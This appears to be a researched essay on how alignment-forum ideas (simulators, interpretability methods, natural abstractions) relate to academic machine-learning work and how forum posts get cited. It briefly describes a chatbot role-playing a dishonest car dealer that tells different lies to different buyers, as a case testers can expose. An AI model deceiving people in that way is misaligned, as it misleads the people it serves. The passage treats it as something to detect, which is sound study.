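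janus was trying to work out what very powerful predictors would be like, whereas Shanahan and colleagues wanted a way to talk about chatbots without treating them as people. They offer role-play as the simple metaphor and simulation as the more exact one, because an actor studies one part in advance, while a chatbot keeps many possible parts open and narrows them as the conversation goes on. janus had objected that calling GPT a role-player implies someone behind the mask. Shanahan and colleagues address this by insisting that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. They also use "simulator" for the model together with the sampling procedure and the user interface, whereas janus usually meant the model alone.

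Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the interface lets the person regenerate that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A player who had chosen an object at the start could not do this. (A model that wrote down its choice in hidden notes could commit to one, as a footnote points out.)

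They also use repeated sampling to distinguish kinds of falsehood. A chatbot that is making something up should give answers with widely varying meanings. One that has learned an error, such as an out-of-date World Cup winner, should repeat it. One playing a dishonest car dealer may also give the same answer each time to any one buyer, but it will tell different lies to buyers who know different things, so a tester can expose it by posing as each of them.

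Anyone can run these tests, but the paper presents them as illustrations and reports no measurements. Its stated aim is "to develop a vocabulary", and it says it need not decide whether simulacra are explicitly represented inside the model, whereas Andreas's first claim is that something of this kind does exist inside models, at least sometimes. The paper also covers only base models, which have had no training beyond prediction. It warns that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may begin to break down after fine-tuning, and most people who use a chatbot are using a fine-tuned one.

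### Where "simulacra" went next

Later papers tend to credit the *Nature* paper. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) attributes the "simulacra and simulator framing" to Shanahan and colleagues, and uses it to explain why a prompt can make a model better at conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also cites the *Nature* paper. Counting only citations to the post would therefore miss some of its influence.

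Counting papers that use the word "simulacra" would exaggerate the influence of janus's post *Simulators*. *Character-LLM* (2023), for example, which trains models to play particular people, takes the word from work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who filled a simulated town with characters run by a language model. janus added a note to *Simulators* naming *Social Simulacra*, an earlier paper by Park's group, as the first published work janus had seen that treated GPT as a simulator.

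The meaning of "simulacra" has also changed. Shanahan and colleagues write that simulacra come into being only when the simulator runs. The 2024 prompting paper, which cites them for the idea, describes a model that took in countless simulacra during training and already contains all possible ones. It uses the idea to motivate its prompts, so its results don't depend on which description is right. Deciding between the two descriptions would take experiments like Andreas's, which look for a character in the activations and then check whether changing it alters the text.

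## Rediscovery in both directions

Andreas and janus described language models in similar terms within months of each other. But academics had developed several methods for looking inside language models years before alignment researchers took them up, sometimes without knowing where they came from. In 2021, a LessWrong author proposed that very different minds should arrive at the same concepts, and in 2024 four researchers at MIT published a closely related hypothesis without citing him.

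### Two communities studying the same models

Around 2016, computational linguists began publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about language. Their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, met in 2018, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference in 2020. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) calls this field NLP interpretability and describes how a second field developed alongside it. Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the academic side, but they discussed the paper with Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two of the best-known people in the second field.

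Mechanistic interpretability started with image models. Olah coined the term in 2020 at OpenAI, when most interpretability work on these models produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Researchers increasingly distrusted these maps, and Olah wanted a name for a different approach, working out a network's computation from its weights. In 2021 he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. There the approach differed much less from existing work, because linguists had been examining neurons, attention patterns and activations for years.

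The people who followed them often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. MATS was a common way into the field. Many hoped that understanding language models would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 they shared most of their research on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing it more widely, for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. An NLP researcher who kept up with arXiv and the conferences could therefore miss most of it.

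Once the newcomers published in academic venues, NLP researchers complained on social media that they were presenting old ideas as new. Jacob Andreas, who had written about language models as agent models, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a co-founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. He named Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, so he almost certainly meant *Representation Engineering*, the October 2023 paper on steering.

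That was a preprint, not a forum post, so publishing on arXiv did not by itself solve the problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe count a paper as mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the alignment community. Much of their evidence for the dispute comes from tweets whose writers were clearly irritated but rarely specified which result repeated which. As the earlier cases show, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors had academic precedents. Probing and activation patching are the clearest other examples.

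### Probing and a lesson learned twice

To build a linear probe for nouns, a researcher might collect the activation *h* for each word in a set of sentences, label the words as nouns or not, and fit

*probability of noun = σ(w·h + b)*

where *σ* squashes any number into the range 0 to 1. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, the activations must contain something that distinguishes nouns. NLP researchers published many such studies in 2016 and 2017.

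They soon ran into trouble. Many probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. An untrained network still passes on which word it received, and a probe with enough examples can simply learn which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control in which each word gets an arbitrary label, so that a probe can only succeed by memorising:

*selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the arbitrary labels*

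A probe that scores 97% on nouns and 95% on arbitrary labels has a selectivity of two points, so its 97% is weak evidence about the language model.

Something similar happened with sparse autoencoders, which turned out to score about as well on untrained transformers as on trained ones. Cunningham and colleagues had not made this comparison. Autoencoders, unlike probes, need no labels, but anyone who had followed the probing debate would have had reason to test untrained models first. Not knowing the older literature led to a missing control, which is more serious than a missing citation.

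### Who first patched activations

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a model causes a particular output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, then runs it on the second again while replacing one activation with its value from the first:

*effect = P(first answer | second prompt, patched) − P(first answer | second prompt)*

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The Eiffel Tower is in" and 0.01 after "The Colosseum is in". If copying the layer-10 activation at the landmark's name from the first prompt to the second raises "Paris" to 0.60, the effect is 0.59, about two-thirds of the largest possible change of 0.89. If patching the same layer at the word "is" raises it only to 0.02, information about the location probably doesn't pass through that position at that layer. Unlike a probe, patching shows whether the model uses the activation. Cunningham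 and colleagues relied on the same idea in their experiment with Bob and Vanessa.

In his popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability, Nanda credited activation patching to a paper from that year, known as ROME, which located where GPT models store facts and then edited them. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out in a footnote that two papers from 2020 had already applied the technique to neural networks. In one, Vig and colleagues traced gender bias in language models by setting internal units to the values they would take if the prompt mentioned, for example, a man instead of a nurse. In the other, Geiger and colleagues swapped activations between inputs to test whether a network reasoned about word meanings the way they proposed.

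The mistake didn't give the forums any credit, because ROME was also an academic paper. ROME shares a co-author, Belinkov, with Vig's paper and cites it, so readers who followed the guide to ROME could find the origin of the method in its references. But Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials tend to begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer who trusts one has no reason to look further back. One wrong attribution in a widely used guide can spread to many papers whose writers never saw the original paper.

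In his guide, Nanda also classed patching as mechanistic and the ROME paper as non-mechanistic, even though ROME used patching. He wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste. That honestly describes a social boundary, but it doesn't help readers much in deciding which older papers are relevant.

### The replies and what changed

The strongest defence of the newcomers is that they had different aims and produced new results. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept part of this. Earlier researchers had catalogued what single attention heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) explained how two heads work together. Given the text "ABABA", one head marks each token with the token before it. The other, called an induction head, finds an earlier "A" and copies the token that followed it, so the model predicts "B". This excited NLP researchers,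 whose own literature had not described it.

Academics had also stayed away from the forums, where a comment might have corrected the record within a day. Many NLP researchers didn't know the forum community existed, though forum researchers may have taken their absence for a lack of interest. ACL's former preprint policy made things worse by discouraging people who were used to posting results immediately. Nanda conceded at a 2023 BlackboxNLP panel that mechanistic researchers had not engaged with specialist NLP venues.

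The two groups then moved closer. The panel was an attempt to bring them together, ACL relaxed its preprint policy in 2024, and established NLP researchers began speaking at mechanistic workshops. Many NLP researchers adopted the word "mechanistic" for their own work. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to the millions that charities linked to effective altruism had put into the field and to prospective PhD students asking for it by name.

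A survey from a year later describes a similar but less complete reconciliation. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) write that the clash eventually led to a productive dialogue, and that researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method. They work at a university in Wrocław and belong to neither camp, but they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for much of the history, so their account isn't independent. They also say that academia has not broadly adopted the term "mechanistic", which seems to conflict with *Mechanistic?*. Both may be right, since Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote mainly about researchers who study language models, while the survey covers explainable AI as a whole.

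Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had trouble finding the early work. They searched three academic databases and warn that these do not list research published on blogs and forums, so a reviewer who followed standard procedure in 2025 would still have missed it. Credit also continued to be misplaced, and by 2026 forum work was being denied credit too, as in the GlitchPatch paper's account of repetition tests.

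### Wentworth's natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post of April 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the project. The starting point is that most details of a physical system make no difference to anything far away. If *X* is the full state of a system, *Y* is something distant and *f(X)* is a short summary of *X*, then

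*P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))*

In other words, someone who knows the summary can predict *Y* about as well as someone who knows everything. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a box of gas, collisions quickly amplify any uncertainty about the molecules' positions until only the conserved quantities are still useful. For a simple gas,

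*pressure on the walls = (2/3) · energy / volume*

so two numbers predict what a sensor on the wall will read.

Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* means that most physical systems have such short summaries. *Human-compatibility* means that the summaries are the concepts people use every day, such as trees and cars. *Convergence* means that many kinds of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. If all three hold, an AI system trained to predict the world will contain the concepts that human values refer to, and its designers can define its goals in terms of them. Wentworth treated the first two claims as empirical questions and hoped to prove theorems about the third. He planned to simulate physical systems, calculate their summaries, and check whether trained networks had learned them. His eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm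 that finds the abstractions in any environment.

The post therefore offered arguments from physics and a research plan, but no measurements of neural networks. Readers questioned it in detail. One distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that short summaries help prediction, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that only one good set of summaries exists. Alignment becomes much easier only if the second is true, and the reader doubted that it is, because cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently and some ancient societies had no number zero.

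Wentworth replied that different minds need not use all the same abstractions. For example, people on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow. He claimed that the possible abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow can't have slightly different ones. He thought this explained how a person can learn a word from a few examples. Another participant objected that concepts depend on tasks and tools, citing Polynesian sailors who navigate by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand the method, and some mistook the imagined island for an emergency refuge.

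The same participant described an earlier attempt at a very similar hypothesis and suggested a test modeled on a 2011 brain-imaging study. In that study, researchers trained a classifier on people's brain activity while they looked at drawings of tools and dwellings or read the words for them. When trained on everyone else's responses to the words, the classifier could reliably classify a left-out person's responses to the pictures in 8 of 12 cases. The suggested test would compare the geometry of concepts in a human brain with that in an AI system.

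### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Three years later, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of the world outside. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and a network that learns enough about either should recover the same world behind them. The paper appeared at ICML 2024 as a position paper, a category for arguments about the field.

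To compare two networks whose activations have different lengths and meanings, they looked at which items each network considers similar. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found the ten nearest neighbours of each item. For item *i*,

*alignment = (1/k) · (number of neighbours that both models share)*

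with *k* = 10, averaged over all the items. If the vision model places a photograph of a lighthouse among ten other pictures, and the language model places its caption among ten captions of which three belong to the same pictures, the lighthouse scores 0.3. For each pair of models they took the best match between any of their layers.

Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reports that the experiment used five vision models and 11 language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models, in a roughly linear relationship. The top score was 0.16, which means the two models shared on average only 1.6 of ten neighbours. That is about 16 times the score expected by chance, which is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with noise or poor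 alignment with large differences. In a separate test of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also resembled each other more.

The choice of measure deserves some suspicion because Huh and colleagues argued for it after seeing a weaker result from another. They first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares every similarity in one model with the corresponding one in the other, and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to comparing neighbours, reasonably arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

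They offered three reasons for convergence. A model that must solve many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and deep networks prefer simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling apart things that occur together from things paired at random, and in theory such a network settles on

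*similarity of a and b = log[P(a and b together) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant*

Suppose a dog appears in 10% of scenes, a leash in 10%, and both in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes. The actual rate is 5 times that, and the natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, dogs and leashes appear together equally often in both, so a vision model and a language model learn the same value, 1.6. Real captions leave things out, and no picture is equivalent to a sentence about an abstract idea. In line with this, the models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

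### Are they the same claim?

The two hypotheses overlap without being equivalent:

| | Natural abstractions | Platonic representations |
|---|---|---|
| What different systems share | Short summaries of things in the world | Similarities between data points |
| Which systems | Humans, AI systems and other minds | Neural networks, with some evidence about brains |
| Why they share it | Few details of a system matter far away | Many tasks, large models, a bias towards simplicity |
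| Role of scale | Not part of the claim | Agreement grows as models improve |
| Evidence at publication | Examples from physics and a plan | Measurements of existing models |

If all the similarities in two networks matched exactly, the vectors in one would be a rotated or reflected copy of those in the other. Any concept that corresponds to a direction in the first would have a counterpart in the second. So if the Platonic hypothesis held exactly, much of Wentworth's convergence claim would follow, at least for neural networks, but this wouldn't show that the shared concepts are short summaries or that humans use them. Wentworth's hypothesis doesn't imply the Platonic one either, because two networks could both have the concepts of dog, cat and wolf while one places dog closer to cat and the other places it closer to wolf.

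*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites nothing by Wentworth or from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. It does cite a paper by Richens and Everitt on why capable agents must learn causal models of the world, and Everitt works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, so the group had read at least some related work. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea grew out of regular meetings in early 2023, when Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Phillip Isola's lab, and three colleagues discussed how scaling affects a model's representations. That account doesn't mention Wentworth either. The group probably reached the idea independently, but they don't appear to have said whether they had heard of the forum's hypothesis.

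Wentworth was also not the first to claim that networks converge. Huh and colleagues cite a long line of academic work on the idea. Lenc and Vedaldi showed in 2015 that the early layers of one vision model could be joined to the later layers of another, with a small trained layer in between, and still give good results. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues proposed an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks are alike. The practice of comparing two systems by their patterns of similarity came from neuroscience in 2008. Wentworth was, however, early in claiming that the convergence would extend to human concepts and that this would help with alignment.

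Alignment researchers have since claimed the MIT paper as part of their own field. *Natural abstractions*, a page in an overview of alignment research, lists it among the outputs of Wentworth's research agenda, so a reader could easily conclude that the agenda produced the paper.

### Tests of convergence in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers found a way to translate one language model's internal representations of sentences into another's, which would be difficult if the two had little in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two features of large models can make their representations appear to agree when they don't. First, when a model's vectors have many dimensions compared with the number of test items, similarity measures such as CKA give a positive score even for unrelated data. Second, deeper models offer more pairs of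 layers to compare. With 32 layers in one model and 24 in the other, a researcher who reports the best match is choosing the highest of 768 scores, some of which will be high by chance.

Their correction starts by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and then repeats the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layer. The score that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time becomes a threshold, *τ*, and

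*corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (maximum score − τ), or 0 if this is negative*

With a maximum of 1, a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30 give a corrected score of 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as the MIT group. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the result "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis, and propose calling the weaker version Aristotelian. It also largely vindicates the MIT group's decision to use neighbours, which the group made for other reasons.

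Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They argue that ten neighbours among 1,024 items capture only coarse structure, because ten is about 1% of the set, equivalent to roughly 10,000 neighbours among a million items. They found that alignment collapses unless the number of neighbours, *k*, grows in proportion to the data, so the models may agree that a photograph shows a dog but not on which other dogs it most resembles. They also report that alignment stops rising with ability among recent language models, contrary to the prediction that it will keep growing with scale. One of the four authors, Alexei Efros, advised three of the four MIT researchers, and told Quanta Magazine that he thought they were wrong.

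*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with each other and reports that models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864, while trained ones had 0.612. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from their shared transformer architecture, and that training makes them less similar. But CKA is the type of measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated, and a comparison among language models can't show whether training on images and training on text produce similar representations.

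Later papers in 2026 tried to explain why the measurements disagree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the neighbour measures and the global ones differ both in what they compare and in how much of the data they cover. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, two networks with different training objectives can rank all distances in the same order and still disagree about the distances themselves. This result is a problem for the strongest reading of the proof by Huh and colleagues, in which both networks reach the same numbers, but it fits the observation about neighbours.

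According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), no measure of similarity can establish what a representation is about. If an animal's brain has a state that occurs when it sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in poor light, the state might mean "horse", with occasional errors, or "horse or badly lit cow", with none. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Even a perfect match between two networks would not show which meaning is right. The objection applies at least as much to Wentworth's hypothesis, because he predicts that the AI system will have the human concept of a tree and not merely something that usually coincides with it.

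None of these experiments tested for the short summaries that Wentworth described. The agreement about neighbours mildly supports his view, since shared categories with different exact distances are roughly what one would expect from his reply about snow. But an overlap of less than two neighbours in ten is weak evidence for the claim that intuitive concepts are never slightly different.

### Lost credit and repeated objections

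Academics whose work the forums overlooked mostly lose citations. Vig, Geiger and their co-authors had published where research is supposed to earn credit, and the guide still omitted their work. Wentworth's loss is harder to measure. He had a grant and an audience on the forums, and the MIT group had the measurements that made the idea testable, so he may have gained more from their paper than he would have from a citation.

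People also had to think of the same objections again, and this repetition was more avoidable. In 2021 a commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggested that the hypothesis was more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because human ideas of justice also depend on evolved social instincts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues thanked an anonymous conference reviewer for asking how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Another 2021 comment pointed out that a system trained on captioned pictures will learn English-language concepts because people wrote the captions. Efros made a related complaint to Quanta Magazine about the MIT group's test data, in which the pictures and captions contain much the same information by design. He said most of the world isn't like that, which is why people visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue. Later, the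 LessWrong post *An Ontology of Representations* generalised the point to both hypotheses, arguing that current systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it.

Repetition has some value when people reach the same idea by different routes. Wentworth reasoned from physics and the MIT group from trends in trained networks, so their agreement is some reason to take the idea seriously. It would be better evidence if either had then checked the other's predictions. The most useful work in this case came from Gröger and colleagues, who knew exactly what they were repeating. They used the MIT group's protocol and the same three families of language model, so their results could show which part of the claim held up.

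Duplication also happens within the forums, even though search is easy and readers share a front page. The post *Abstractions are not Natural*, which criticises Wentworth's hypothesis, was essentially finished when someone told its author that an existing post, *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, covered much of the same ground. The author published it anyway, with a note about the overlap, because its argument approached the question slightly differently.

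## What publication and citation counts show

No published study appears to have measured how often machine learning papers cite posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. In one thread, a reader guessed that *interpreting GPT* was the LessWrong post most cited in academic papers, but nobody there had figures to check it. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed work and leaves the two sites to future research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of conference papers, also lists forum posts and citation networks as possible next steps.

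Two datasets show how much alignment research appeared in different venues and what it was about, but neither measures uptake. One compares the Alignment Forum with arXiv in 2022, and the other covers safety papers at the main conferences from 2019 to 2026.

### Posts and preprints in 2022

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to collect all of the field's research. Several of them also worked on ideas that later spread beyond the forums. Logan Smith joined the sparse autoencoder project, and Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, then at Conjecture, went on to write the role-play paper with Shanahan.

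On 21 March 2022 the researchers downloaded every Alignment Forum post except event announcements, 2,138 in all. ArXiv has no category for alignment, so they had to choose the papers themselves. They started from a 2020 bibliography and added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and some they had found themselves, for a total of 707. One compiler of the 2020 bibliography explained under *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* that they had found papers mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following the references in review articles. They could easily have missed a relevant paper by someone those organisations didn't know. The compiler also thought that papers by Dan Hendrycks barely qualified, because they would probably exist even if nobody were worried about the safety of very powerful AI.

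By these figures, the forum had three posts for every arXiv paper. But the number of arXiv papers that Kirchner and colleagues had collected fell sharply after 2019, and they suspected they had missed recent ones. They trained a classifier to tell their 707 papers from 1,679 others that those papers cited. Given one paper from each group, it scored the alignment paper higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above 75%. With these included, the forum had fewer than half as many items as arXiv. The classifier was too weak to establish that all the added papers were alignment research, so the ratio of posts to papers depends mostly on where one draws the boundary of the field.

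To see what the posts and papers were about, Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, a model that turns a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. Posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the first few paragraphs instead. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the posts and papers into five clusters.

| Cluster | Items | Most frequent authors | More common on |
|---|---|---|---|
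| Alignment foundations | 988 | Armstrong (154), Garrabrant (95) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Armstrong (54), Byrnes (32) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Steinhardt (20), Hendrycks (17) | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Levine (55), Abbeel (34) | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo (21), Dafoe (19) | Alignment Forum |

"Tool" alignment concerns systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models, while "agent" alignment concerns systems that act in an environment. Theory tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The clusters add up to 3,201 items, 356 more than the posts and papers combined, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain why. They chose the number of clusters, five, partly by judgement, and looked at who had published in each cluster before naming it. Some of the separation may also come from style, since the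 opening of a forum post is written differently from an abstract.

The clusters show that posts and papers covered different subjects, but not whether ideas passed from one to the other. Kirchner and colleagues could have looked for this in the references of the arXiv papers they collected, but they followed those references only to other arXiv papers. They also collected their data before the grokking analysis, *Simulators*, the sparse autoencoder report, *SolidGoldMagikarp* and activation addition appeared.

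### Safety papers at the main conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* classified every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 and found that 2,328 of the 55,794 were about AI safety. A grant from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, supported the work.

| Year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
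| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes. The safety class covers work on advanced AI and misalignment, while work on hallucination, explanation or fairness goes in other classes. The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper. The team published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper so that anyone can check a decision, but admits that the boundaries are fuzzy.

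A separate count gave similar results. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a critique of the field for ignoring racism against Black people, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. It also used DeepSeek models, so the two counts could share some errors, but a Google model's decisions to keep or drop a paper at the first stage matched theirs 98% of the time. The second stage removed papers in which safety was only a side issue, cutting the total from 3,172 to 2,182. A stricter definition of a safety paper can therefore lower the count by almost a third, but the steep rise remains.

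Alignment foundations was the largest cluster on the forum in 2022, with 988 items. The nearest topic in the conference count, agent foundations, has 27 papers, about 1% of the safety total. The categories don't match exactly, but the theoretical work common on the forum is almost absent from these conferences. Interpretability is the largest conference topic, with 657 papers, and most of the forum posts that reached the literature were about interpretability.

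The team also searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. The team then assigned each paper a primary organisation, the one presumed to have led the work. MATS came first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

MATS's position partly reflects the counting rules. A company counts as primary only if its staff led the paper, whereas a fellowship programme can count as the host even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind leads with 107 papers, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by ETO, a Georgetown University research group that tracks technology, names Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety research.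 ETO ranks institutions in general, while the conference team looked only for names on its list.

Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is smaller, appears in only 10. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for Wentworth's work on natural abstractions and for activation addition, but neither project appears to have led to a paper at these conferences. A count of accepted papers misses much of what such grants produce.

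In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve were, or 16%. These are lower bounds, because the search covered only the first page and the first part of the acknowledgements. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to about 17%. Most of the growth has therefore come from people outside these organisations, which also supply many of the forums' writers.

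The count does not show that the forums have lost influence, because it treats a professor who took a method from the Alignment Forum the same as one who has never heard of it. It also omits much of the work that began as posts. It covers the conferences that accepted Nanda's grokking paper and the sparse autoencoder paper, but leaves out Manheim and Garrabrant's preprint, Turner's preprint and Rimsky's paper at a computational linguistics conference. It does not identify which of the included papers started on a forum.

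### Why posts are hard to count

While planning a review of LessWrong's posts from 2018, the site's team asked in *What are the requirements for being citable* how a post could become a valid source for Google Scholar or Wikipedia. Google Scholar, which many researchers use to find papers and count citations, collects pages automatically, looking for tags in a page's code that give the title, author and date. One commenter pointed out that LessWrong could generate these tags from information it already had. Another had found one of their own Alignment Forum posts on Google Scholar. It had no citations listed, so they guessed that Google Scholar had picked it up because of its formatting. Wikipedia was harder because anyone can post on LessWrong, so a post gains no authority from being there.

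In January 2023 a user asked for a feature that produces references in BibTeX, the format that LaTeX users need. MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer each other's questions, already had one. Someone replied that the feature would be easy to add but much less useful unless Google Scholar also counted the citations.

Forum posts have no standard citation format, so writers improvise. One user who wanted to connect AI alignment with law asked *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source* and settled on citing it as a blog. The reference list of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) gives "Alignment Forum" as the author of a post, so a search for the real author's name would miss it. A search for the forum's web address would find that reference but miss any that give no address. In software engineering, where researchers also rely on blogs,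 *Grey Literature in Software Engineering* (2021) examined 1,246 references to unreviewed material in review articles and found that 309 gave no web address. If alignment papers are similar, a search for the forums' addresses would miss about a quarter of the citations.

Preprints can cause confusion too, but it's easier to clear up. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) cites the 2022 study by Kirchner and colleagues under a different title, *Researching Alignment Research*, but the reference includes an arXiv number that identifies the paper. Posts have no such number, and the same post can have separate addresses on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading both forums.

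Citation counts for forum posts probably miss the most citations when a post is later published as a paper, because later work cites the paper instead. Later papers on grokking, for example, cite the ICLR paper and not the post. Citations can also go to a web version instead of a preprint. A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team remarked that arXiv copies of some of the team's papers had almost no citations, presumably because people cite the originals on the company's site.

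Citation-based searches also undercount blog posts. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former financial trader started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out those on safety. The resulting database holds close to 4,000 papers. He warned that it under-represents blog posts, and told a reader that he hadn't found a good systematic way to collect them.

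### Whether more posts should become papers

Jan Brauner, an AI safety researcher, started the forum discussion in which Nanda reported arXiv's refusals. He argued in August 2022 that many posts belonged on arXiv, where readers could find them through Google Scholar and newsletters that pick out new preprints. He expected citations to accumulate where people could see them, attracting more readers and more citations. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns* (2024) describes this pattern, known as the Matthew effect, as well documented. Brauner also thought that an arXiv paper would establish whose idea it was and give other researchers something more respectable to cite, but that most LessWrong posts should stay where they were.

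A commenter who had prepared evidence summaries for governments and companies supported him, saying that these summaries almost always left out anything not listed in publication databases. Another saw little benefit beyond status, because a web search on AI safety already brought up the forums first. Brauner had estimated that submission could take less than an hour, but Nanda's experience and the hours Manheim and Rice spent on their papers suggest that this was optimistic. ArXiv later also refused a PDF of a long series of posts on brain-like AI, and the author put it on another repository.

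The evidence that visibility matters is stronger than the evidence that arXiv is the best way to get it. *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 8,000 papers shared by popular Twitter accounts with similar papers those accounts had not shared. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times that of the matched papers. Some of the gap may be because influencers choose better papers in ways the matching didn't capture. But the result fits Nanda's impression that Twitter did more for the grokking work than ICLR did.

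Some people did not want alignment research to spread. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, who had worked on the grokking paper, asked *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They worried that understanding how a network works could help people make AI more capable faster than it helped them make AI safer. Interpretability had contributed little to more powerful systems so far, but they thought this might only mean that it was not yet good enough to help with anything. They expected tools that became more useful for safety to become more useful for capabilities too.

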